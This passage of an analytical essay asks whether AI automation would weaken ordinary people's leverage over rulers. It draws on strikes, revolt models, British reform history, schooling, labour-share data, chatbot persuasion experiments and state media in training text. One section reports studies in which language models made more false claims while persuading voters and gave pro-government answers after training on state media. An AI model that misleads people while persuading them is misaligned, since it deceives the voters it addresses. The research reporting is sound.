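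Mitchell explains well how miners could win concessions, but he does not test whether countries with more miners democratized sooner. In Belgium, strikes and the vote were directly linked. In April 1893 its parliament rejected a proposal to give all men the vote, and workers, with coal miners prominent among them, began a general strike. Soldiers killed several strikers, but within about a week parliament gave way. The electorate grew roughly tenfold, although richer and better-educated men received extra votes. Another general strike in 1902 failed to abolish the extra votes.

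Two British miners' strikes show how much it matters whether a government can get around a strike. In early 1974 the miners struck during an oil crisis, and the government called an election over the dispute and lost office. Margaret Thatcher's government later prepared for a strike by stockpiling coal at power stations and arranging to burn more oil. When the miners walked out in March 1984, the power stations kept running, and the miners went back a year later without an agreement. The strike also failed because the union was divided and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working.

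Computing is even easier to reroute than oil. If technicians walked out of one data center, an AI company with spare capacity could send its customers' requests to another country within a second. But an automated economy would still need people to repair power lines, run chip factories and unload ships until machines could do those jobs. Unlike most office workers, people in these jobs can close a bottleneck, and they can use that power to keep the machines out. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States for three days. They won a 62 percent raise over six years and, a few months later, limits on automation.

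The owners of AI might gain the power that strikers lose. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho suggests that a few companies could in effect stage a national strike by cutting off a country's access to AI it had come to rely on.

### When a revolt pays

Unlike a strike, which interrupts production, a revolution can permanently take it from its owners. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them because the elites feared a revolution and could not prevent it with promises alone. Garfinkel uses this model to argue that automation threatens democracy.

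Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, presents a simple version. Let θ be the elite's share of national income, so that citizens receive 1 − θ. A revolt destroys a share μ of the economy permanently, and citizens keep everything that is left, 1 − μ. If revolts always succeed, as the model assumes, they pay whenever

θ > μ,

that is, whenever the elite takes a larger share than the revolt would destroy. If the elite's share is 0.5 and a revolt destroys 0.3, citizens get 0.7 by revolting and 0.5 by staying at home.

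The elite could offer citizens money instead. But citizens can organize a revolt only at certain moments, such as after a bad harvest or a lost war, and afterward the elite has no reason to keep paying. Suppose a revolt threatens one year in ten, and the elite hands over another 0.25 each time. Citizens would average 0.525 a year (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25), well below the 0.7 they would get by revolting, so they should revolt while they can. If they had the vote, they could tax the elite by 0.25 every year and receive 0.75. The vote makes the promise credible because it lets citizens claim the money even in years when no revolt threatens.

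Surprisingly, a more frequent threat of revolt can help the elite keep power in the model. If citizens could threaten a revolt nine years in ten, the same payments would bring their average to 0.725, and the elite could keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state without real democracy while Britain and France extended the vote. German men already had the vote, but their parliament was weak and landlords controlled much of the rural vote.

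Now suppose that AI raises the elite's share of income to 0.9, leaving citizens with 0.1, and that a failed revolt would leave them with nothing. If a revolt still destroys 0.3, a 20 percent chance of success is worth 0.14 to citizens (0.2 × 0.7), so they should revolt. A 10 percent chance is worth only 0.07, so they should not. The lowest chance worth taking is about 14 percent, compared with 71 percent when they had half of the income. AI could therefore make revolution more likely, because inequality makes people willing to accept much worse odds, or less likely, because automated repression worsens those odds, depending on which effect is larger.

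The result in this example depends on what happens after a failed revolt. If citizens went back to their old income of 0.1, even a 10 percent chance of success would be worth taking, because the revolt would be worth 0.16 (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1). If they lost that income and also faced prison or death, which they considered as bad as losing a further 0.1, a revolt with a 20 percent chance would be worth only 0.06 (0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.1). A revolt might also wreck the data centers. If it destroyed 95 percent of the economy, it would leave citizens worse off even if it were certain to succeed.

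The example is also stated in shares of the economy, but people care about how well they live. If AI made the economy ten times larger, citizens who received a tenth of it would have twice as much as when they received half of the old one. They might resent the elite but still not risk their lives.

In *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, the economist Thomas Apolte (2010) criticizes Acemoglu and Robinson for leaving out how hard it is for citizens to act together. Each citizen would benefit from a successful revolution without joining it, and so would rather let others risk being shot. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the problem by assuming that revolutionaries can exclude anyone who didn't take part from the gains. This is hard to do in practice, which is one reason very unequal countries can go for generations without a revolution.

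Elites can also refuse to give people either money or the vote. According to the summary of Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, elites may be forced to create democracy when repression is hard enough and their promises are not credible. Easy repression removes the first condition. It also makes the vote a weaker guarantee. The 2000 model assumes that elites cannot take the vote back, because excluding people is hard once they have parties. A ruler with automated police might find it much easier.

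### Britain's reform of 1832

In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked Parliament to extend the vote, saying, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." That may not have been his only reason, since his party, the Whigs, also expected new voters to support it. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, looked for better evidence in the riots that had broken out the previous summer. Farm laborers in much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work.

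The reform bill passed its first important vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. The Whigs and their Radical allies supported it, and nearly all Tories opposed it. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the election results there with those of earlier elections. Each additional riot near a constituency was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the share of its seats won by reformers.

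Reformers' average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent and describe this as about half of the increase, although it is closer to 38 percent. Riots may also have been more common in places that were turning toward reform for other reasons. Aidt and Franck therefore predicted the number of riots in each constituency from its walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began. The riots had spread along roads that existed long before the election. This method gave much larger estimates, enough to explain the whole rise. The riots also did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, before most of the riots took place.

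The political scientist Sebastian Saiegh disputes these results in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (2024). He attributes the larger estimates to the assumption that every riot had the same effect everywhere. In his view, the historical evidence does not support the claim that riots got the bill passed or that voters acted out of fear of revolution. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines how members voted on the bill in March 1831 and finds that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role.

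Evidence from other countries fits the idea that elites responded to danger. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe raised the odds of voting reform in neighboring countries by 75 percent. A 10 percent chance of reform, for example, would rise to about 16 percent. But news of a revolution can also give reformers ideas and hope, so the pattern does not prove that rulers were afraid.

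The rioters gained little, even if the riots helped the bill pass. The government hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The reform gave the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers, raising the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Most farm laborers had to wait until 1884. A threat from the poor may have helped the middle class, whose support the elite could win with smaller concessions.

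### Serfs, slaves and the freedom to leave

English agriculture depended on farm laborers in 1830, and equally necessary workers have often been much less free. In a 1970 essay on the causes of serfdom and slavery, the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all coexist. Where land is plentiful, a peasant can farm for himself instead of paying rent. A landowner who wants to live off other people's work must then stop them from leaving.

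Russia was Domar's main example. As the state expanded to the south and east in the sixteenth century, peasants moved to the new land and left the estates that supported the tsar's cavalrymen. Peasants had been free to leave their landlords around St. George's Day each November, but the tsar needed the cavalrymen, who needed peasants to work their estates. Peasants became serfs as the government began suspending this right in the 1580s and then, in the law code of 1649, let landlords recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled.

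Scarce labor does not always lead to serfdom, as Domar acknowledged. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of western Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and serfdom declined there. In 2011 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained how scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. When workers are scarce, each worker's output is worth more, so an employer gains more by forcing them to work hard. But other employers and growing towns also want workers, who therefore have better places to escape to. Coercion increases if the first effect is stronger and decreases if the second is.

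Losing economic value has one advantage for people who cannot leave or refuse work, because nobody has much reason to enslave people whose work a machine can do for less. But if AI reduced demand for labor everywhere, workers with a cruel employer would have fewer other jobs to go to, so people who still had useful jobs might be easier to mistreat than they are now.

### Why states built schools

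Mass schooling is often cited as a benefit people received because their work was valuable. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in 2006 that factory owners supported public schools because machines became more profitable when skilled people ran them. They found that members of Parliament were more likely to vote for England's Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary schooling, if their constituencies had industries that needed skilled workers.

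Factories did not always need educated workers. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix 2023) reports that the proportion of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910, because mechanized factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled workers who each did one small task. Twentieth-century factories needed workers who could read a machine's instructions and repair it. Galor and Moav's explanation therefore fits 1902 better than the beginnings of public schooling.

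Frederick the Great made school compulsory in Prussia in 1763, when the country had hardly any factories. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that such rulers wanted obedient subjects. In a 2021 study of 109 countries over two centuries, she found that states typically began to control primary schooling about a century before they became democracies. In three-quarters of the countries, most children already had access to primary schooling by the time democracy arrived. In later work she found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars had shown them what a disobedient population could do. Chile, for example, passed its first national law on primary education in 1860, the year after a civil war.

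Paglayan's evidence covers far more countries than Galor and Moav's single vote in Parliament, and it better explains why so many dictators built schools. But states can build schools for different reasons at different times, and her account of primary schools does not rule out that employers later pushed for secondary and technical education.

The dispute affects what we should expect from AI. Carvalho thinks elites who no longer depended on human skills would have an incentive to undo public education, which follows if Galor and Moav are right. But if Paglayan is right, a state might keep its schools open for as long as it worried about disorder, so open schools would be poor evidence that children's future work still gave them any leverage.

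The kind of work employers need may also affect democracy more directly. Boix argues that in the twentieth century assembly lines and offices created demand for millions of workers with moderate skills, which raised their wages and narrowed inequality. Wealthy people then had less to fear from voters, which made democracy easier for them to accept. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, inequality pushes elites toward democracy by making revolt more attractive. Both can be true, but in an AI economy with high inequality and little chance of a successful revolt, elites would have neither reason to accept democracy.

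### Voters who do not work

Retired people have political influence even though they cannot strike, which is the obvious objection to the idea that such influence depends on work. Since 2011 Britain has generally raised its state pension each year by the rise in prices, the rise in earnings or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest, and both main parties have been reluctant to change this promise.

Pensioners may owe this influence partly to workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. Britain froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020 while pensions kept rising, which fits that explanation, because most workers expect to grow old and far fewer expect to be unemployed for long. But pensioners are also more likely to vote, and many people think they have earned their pensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workers' expectations.

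In 2023, French workers fought a rise in the pension age from 62 to 64. More than a million people marched on several days, refinery workers stopped fuel deliveries and garbage piled up in Paris, but the government pushed the change through. In late 2025, a new government without a majority needed the Socialists' support to pass its budget, and parliament suspended the increase. The protests had helped keep the issue alive, but the suspension came because the Socialists held seats the government needed.

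People who do not work can cause disruption in other ways. In April 1977 disabled Americans occupied a federal office in San Francisco for more than three weeks and got the government to issue anti-discrimination rules it had delayed for years. They had help from people with jobs, including union members, and the government was unwilling to starve them out.

If AI took most jobs, people without work would be most of the electorate rather than a minority who depended on workers' sympathy, and those who still had jobs would have good reason to expect to lose them. This makes the objection stronger than the example of today's pensioners suggests, as long as elections decide who governs. The objection fails in places without such elections, such as the Gulf monarchies.

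### Wages and jobs in 2026

The American labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). That is a larger change than Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they describe the share as remarkably stable, and nearly all of it happened before generative AI. Economists have blamed the decline on technology, foreign trade, the growth of dominant companies, weaker unions and an aging population.

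Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If a worker produces $100 an hour and receives 60 percent of it, she earns $60. If automation raises output to $140 an hour and cuts her share to 50 percent, she earns $70. Autor and Kausik show that in a competitive economy wages peak at a particular labor share, and estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share.

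These estimates are weaker than the general point. In the simplest version of Autor and Kausik's formula, a 1 percent fall in the labor share λ changes wages by

λ ln(k) − 1 percent,

where k is the capital available for each hour of work. In the United States k is in the hundreds if one counts it in dollars, and the formula gives a gain. If one counts it in thousands of dollars, k is less than one, its logarithm is negative and the formula gives a loss. A real effect on wages cannot depend on that choice. Autor and Kausik also say that wages would fall if the labor share were dropping because of companies' market power, and that a society in which workers own little capital might face political dangers like those of oil states.

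Evidence on jobs exposed to AI is mixed. Using American payroll records, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no similar decline. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations. Both studies mostly cover a period before AI systems could do a full day's programming without help.

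The American pattern can reduce workers' leverage even if few people lose their jobs. A company that stops hiring beginners can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone, and people it never hired cannot strike against it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long-run outcome if computers could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued economic growth, from accessory work, which is not. His possible bottlenecks include food, energy, logistics, policing and national security. Accessory work might include the arts, fine dining and perhaps the courts. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but some accessory work may remain entirely human.

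Wages would then settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person. If machines could do a nurse's work for $30,000 a year, no hospital would pay a nurse much more than that. Total output would be proportional to computing power plus human work, with the work measured as the computing power it saves. The table shows an example in which all human work is worth 100 units.

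| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stay the same while the labor share falls toward zero. In the last row, if everybody went on strike and computers could take over without delay, output would fall by only 1 percent.

In 1912 about a million British coal miners, roughly one worker in twenty, went on strike, and within about a month Parliament had passed a law on their minimum pay. The miners earned a small share of national income, but factories and railways could not run without them. Today a much smaller group can do more damage. Labor's share of national income is therefore a poor measure of workers' leverage on its own. It could stay high even as machines took over the work that other industries depend on, or fall a long way while a few groups of workers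 could still bring the economy to a halt.

Restrepo's result depends on computers being able to do everything and on computing power growing without limit, so it describes where an economy could end up but not when. People might also give up their leverage sooner than they have to. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs if guaranteed their current salary, and those who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs would accept less. One in five would stay even if offered 120 percent of their pay to leave. A government that guaranteed salaries this way could make most workers better off, but those who left their jobs could no longer strike if it later cut the payments.

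## Public belief and consent

Cultural power is influence over what people believe, what they want and what they think others believe. People are reluctant to strike, march or refuse to pay a tax alone, so they first have to guess whether others will join them. A ruler who can influence that guess may never need to send soldiers. Rulers have needed priests, teachers, journalists and many others to exercise cultural power for them, and AI can already do part of that work.

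### Hume's guards

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume asked how a few people govern so many. The many are stronger, so he concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion." A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks "like men, by their opinion."

Hume divided opinion into three beliefs: that the government is useful and as good as any likely replacement, that the ruler has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. Fear and self-interest also make people obey, but he thought both depended on opinion. A tyrant's own strength can threaten only a few people, so a whole country fears him because people expect others to carry out his orders, which Hume called the "presumed opinion of others." Likewise, people will work for a future reward only if they expect the ruler to be able to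 provide it.

A government can therefore survive even if everyone privately despises it, as long as each person thinks the rest will obey. Automated force would undermine Hume's premise that the governed are stronger, since drones have no opinion about who should rule. But somebody would still have to command and repair the drones, and Hume also wrote that a government is secure if either people in general or "those who have the force in their hands" think well of it.

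### People who hide what they think

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained why some major revolutions surprise nearly everyone. People who dislike their government tend to hide that while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes the opposition look weaker. If the opposition appears to grow even slightly, perhaps because of a trivial event, support for the government can collapse.

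Suppose all 1,000 people in a town want the government gone. Ten will protest whatever happens. Another 40 will join once they see 11 people in the square, 150 more once they see 50, and the remaining 800 once they see 200. The ten protest every week, and no one joins them. Then one of the 40 loses his temper and joins. The other 39 follow, which makes 50, then the 150, and then the 800. The whole town is now protesting, although 999 of its people dislike the government no more than they did the day before.

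The crowds in Leipzig in 1989 grew in roughly this way, from several thousand people in late September to more than 200,000 by late October. Each march showed people who had stayed home that they were not alone. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that people do not like hiding their views, which helps explain why they stop so quickly once it seems safe.

The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Nobody can observe how many others must act before each person will join them, so almost any sudden collapse seems to fit. Some dictators who look popular really are. In early 2015 the political scientist Timothy Frye and his colleagues showed Russians a list of politicians and asked only how many they supported. Some lists included Vladimir Putin and the rest did not, so the researchers could estimate his support from the difference in the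 averages without anyone having to reveal an opinion of him. The estimate was about 80 percent, compared with more than 85 percent when interviewers asked directly.

Hidden dissent is dangerous to a ruler partly because he can't see it either. A government that used AI to read everyone's messages could learn what people thought while they still didn't know one another's views. In the town above, it would only have to keep the eleventh protester at home to stop the protest from growing.

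### Dictators who want to seem competent

Many twentieth-century dictators publicized their brutality to make people afraid. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that a newer kind of ruler, including Putin and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, survived mainly by managing information. Such rulers hold elections, talk about economic growth and public services, and try to conceal any violence they use. They want people to think they govern well, but do not try to give them a new set of values as Hitler and Stalin did.

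Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. There were more than ten political killings a year under 62 percent of those who took power in the 1980s, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for leaders who took power in the 1970s to 16 percent for those who did so in the 2000s. Human rights groups have become better at finding such cases, so the real decline may be larger.

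Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore was an early master of suppressing protest without violence. When students occupied school buildings, he cut off the water and electricity and told their parents that dysentery would spread, and the parents ended the protest. Lee later told China's premier, Li Peng, that this was a better approach than the massacre around Tiananmen Square, and Li replied that his government was inexperienced in these matters.

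*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a ruler whose citizens cannot tell directly whether he is competent. They judge from their living standards, state propaganda and what a well-informed minority tells them through independent media. If they decide that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can pay for propaganda, censor the media, buy off the informed minority or equip the police, but all of this takes money that could have raised living standards. Polling data fit the idea that a minority is better informed. Highly educated people approve of their government more than others do in democracies but are more critical of it in dictatorships.

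The fall in violence is better documented than its cause. Guriev and Treisman emphasize rising education, but dictators may also have killed less because they feared what would happen to them after leaving office. Among those with no recorded political killings, 36 percent went into exile, went to prison or died within a year of leaving office, compared with 86 percent of those with more than 10,000 killings a year.

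Rulers can also return to ruling by fear. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army, and by the end of the year police had detained nearly 20,000 people for opposing the war. This suggests that rulers manage information only while it costs them less than repression. AI could make both propaganda and policing cheaper. If propaganda became much cheaper and policing did not, rulers would have more reason to seek public approval, but if policing became cheap enough, they could stop seeking it.

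### What one radio station achieved

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis before Tutsi-led rebels defeated the government in July. The country's most popular radio station, RTLM, called for the killing and told listeners that the authorities would not punish it.

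Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the effect of the broadcasts by comparing each village's radio reception with the number of its people later prosecuted. Rwanda is very hilly, and whether a village could receive RTLM depended largely on which hills blocked the signal. Where reception was one standard deviation better, 12 to 13 percent more people had taken part in the violence. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. He attributes about 51,000 of 509,000 prosecutions, or 10 percent, to RTLM.

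The broadcasts increased participation in organized militias by about 22,000 people, some 16,000 of whom joined because of reception in neighboring villages. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who heard the station and then recruited in person. The station seems to have worked largely by persuading a few people who could mobilize many others.

Ten percent is a horrifying share of the killers for one radio station to account for, but it means that most participants would have taken part without it. The estimate also has weaknesses. Yanagizawa-Drott measured who could receive the station, not who listened to it. And a broadcast that promises killers they will go unpunished tells people about the use of force as well as stirring up hatred, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of hatred.

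### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them. The conversations took about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. On a 100-point scale, Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris, and Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

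The researchers also tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where Scientific American reports even more striking results. The effect reached double digits when people in Massachusetts discussed legalizing psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few of them probably had lifelong loyalties. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. These effects are only loosely comparable, because a voter who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale still votes the same way.

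Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger set of experiments in Britain, with more than 91,000 conversations, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved them by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5.

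These results give little support to the fear that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point. The most effective instruction was to offer a lot of facts and evidence. Training for persuasion also helped, and made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024. Governments and large companies would therefore have trouble keeping this ability to themselves.

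But the models made more false claims when the researchers told them to use information:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

In the most persuasive combinations, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16 percent inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A propagandist might therefore lose little persuasive power by being truthful, but would have to check many claims that would work just as well unchecked. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people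 had kept between 36 and 42 percent of the change in their opinions.

More recent models can persuade people better than professionals can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached, but a government using AI for propaganda would have no reason to impose those limits.

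Getting people to act is a different problem from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But telling the models to give facts about the issue, which was among the best instructions for changing opinions, produced the fewest extra signatures. The gains came mostly from people who already sympathized with the petition.

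### State media inside language models

A government can influence a chatbot's answers without owning it. Language models learn from large amounts of online text, and a state that controls the press writes or approves much of what people can read about politics. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced this influence in six studies. In one open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched state-coordinated media. These were 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, but the share was as high as 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from such media, which suggests that their developers had trained them on similar text.

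To test whether this text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave an open model extra training on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. They then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Raters who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese one more favorable to the government in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The team has since repeated the main tests on newer models and found much the same pattern.

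A comparison of 37 countries also found that where the press was less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* that none of their studies could prove the case alone. They did not test whether the answers made readers think better of the government.

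China also controls its own models directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Influence through training text reaches further, because it affects models from American companies that China does not regulate. It also converts political power into cultural power unusually cheaply, because Beijing pays for its newspapers once and foreign companies then spread the newspapers' views for free, usually unintentionally.

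### Why the experiments say little about loyalty or revolt

Participants in these persuasion experiments were paid. Those in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and nobody argued for the other side in the same conversation. Outside a laboratory, most people would rather not discuss policy with a machine. Suppose a tenth of voters have such a conversation, it changes the voting intentions of 3 percent of them, and a third of those changes last until election day. The conversations would then change one vote in a thousand.

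That could decide a very close election, but the figure would be much larger if people did not have to seek out the conversation. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. An assistant that leaned slightly toward one party in every answer would reach its users through their ordinary use. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure the effect of years of such answers.

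Loyalty means continuing to obey when doing so requires sacrifice. A person who moves from 50 to 60 on a question about rail fares has not shown that he would pay a new tax, inform on a neighbor or fight. Even signing the petition required only a name and email address. The Rwandan evidence is about far more serious behavior, but a government and armed militias backed the radio station.

Revolt is even further from what the experiments measured, because it depends on what people expect others to do. A chatbot could persuade every citizen in private that the government was failing without any of them learning that the others agreed. A government could also leave private opinions alone and fake public ones. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that people working for the Chinese government posted about 448 million fake comments a year on social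 media. Most of the comments praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics. AI could produce such comments without people to write them. Readers might learn to ignore all online praise as fake, but they would then know even less about what their neighbors thought, and that might help the government just as much.

### Whose belief would still matter

AI can replace the people who write, teach and broadcast, but it cannot believe something on the public's behalf. A ruler who needs taxes and soldiers benefits greatly when millions of people think he deserves to be obeyed, because they pay more willingly and troops are less likely to change sides. Public belief constrains him only while he needs something that disillusioned people could refuse to give.

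If machines did the work and the policing, a ruler could let people think what they liked. He might even stop censoring them, because criticism would no longer have any effect, so a free press would be poor evidence that the public had any power. He would still have to worry about hostile people who could damage power lines, and public opinion would still matter wherever officials counted votes honestly and losers left office. He might also want to be admired, but he could usually get admiration from flatterers.

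The opinions that still mattered would be those of the people who command, maintain or own the machines. OpenAI's staff showed how much such opinions can matter in November 2023, after the board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees were not acting for the public, and many owned stakes that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

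The dispute also shows why Hume included property among his three opinions. An owner who does not operate the machines controls them only while their operators accept his right, as owner, to instruct them. A ruler who seized a data center would need its engineers to accept his claim instead of the owner's, or at least to expect everyone else to accept it.

A smaller staff contains fewer possible dissenters. Suppose any one technician could disable the system, and each has a 2 percent chance of becoming opposed enough to the ruler to do it. With 50 technicians, the chance that at least one would act is about 64 percent. With five, it is about 10 percent. The ruler could lower the odds further by paying the five extremely well and watching them closely, which he could not afford to do for a whole population.

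Propaganda would be less useful against the technicians, who would belong to the informed minority in Guriev and Treisman's model. Some of them would know exactly what the machines had done, but that would not be enough to make them act. If it took several technicians to stop the system, each might wait for the others to object first, like the people in Kuran's account who hide their views from their neighbors.

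## Checks that would remain if rulers did not need the public

Suppose a ruler does not need the public's taxes, soldiers, work or obedience, and a few well-paid technicians keep his machines running. He might still face judges, rivals, foreign governments and people with strong moral convictions. They can restrain him only if they can withhold something he wants or control something he cannot take. They may use that power to protect only themselves.

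### Constitutions as agreements to resist together

Presidents usually obey judges, even though judges have no army to enforce their rulings. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks why a popular president would respect constitutional limits on a war that he and most of the country think necessary. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, offered an answer. Officials respect limits when it is in their interest, which it is when citizens would act together against a violation. Citizens find this hard because they disagree about what counts as a violation, and because a ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with another. A constitution helps by settling in advance which acts everybody will treat as violations.

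Suppose two groups would each lose 4 if the ruler broke the rules. A group that resists loses 1, but if both resist, they remove him and avoid the loss of 4. A group that resists alone fails and loses 5 in total, so each resists only if it expects the other to. If both know that canceling an election is the signal to resist, a ruler who wants to keep his job will hold the election.

Now let p be the chance that united resistance succeeds. Resisting is worthwhile only if

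4p > 1,

so p has to be above 25 percent. If automated force cut it to 10 percent, the two groups could agree completely about the rules and still not defend them. A constitution coordinates whatever leverage people have, but it does not give them any.

Officials can also coordinate around a constitution. On January 2, 2021, President Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than his losing margin in the state. Raffensperger refused. He had no troops, but he could withhold a certified result, which Congress, the courts and the army would act on. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) likewise connects legal order with coordination. A court that publicly declares an act unlawful lets many people respond to the same violation. In an automated state, the certificate or the judgment would matter only if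 the people who commanded the machines, or the machines themselves, acted on it.

Many countries have no such agreement to preserve. Just over a quarter of humanity lives in electoral or liberal democracies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sonia Mittal and Weingast, in a paper that PolicyEd presents, cite research showing that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

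### The survival of rich democracies

Rich democracies have lasted much longer than poor ones. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi compared 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 in *Modernization* (1997). Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, and none fell, while 39 of 69 poorer democracies did.

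Przeworski later explained this by arguing that people who lose an election in a rich country still live comfortably, so they would gain little they need by fighting for total control and might lose a great deal. If that is right, an AI boom could make democracy safer, provided that the losers share in it.

But all of those 32 countries also needed their people as workers and taxpayers, so we cannot tell from the record whether wealth would have protected democracy without that need. AI could also raise the stakes of an election. A party that loses today can usually run again in a few years. If the winner could use automated force to stay in office permanently, both sides would have more reason to fight over the result.

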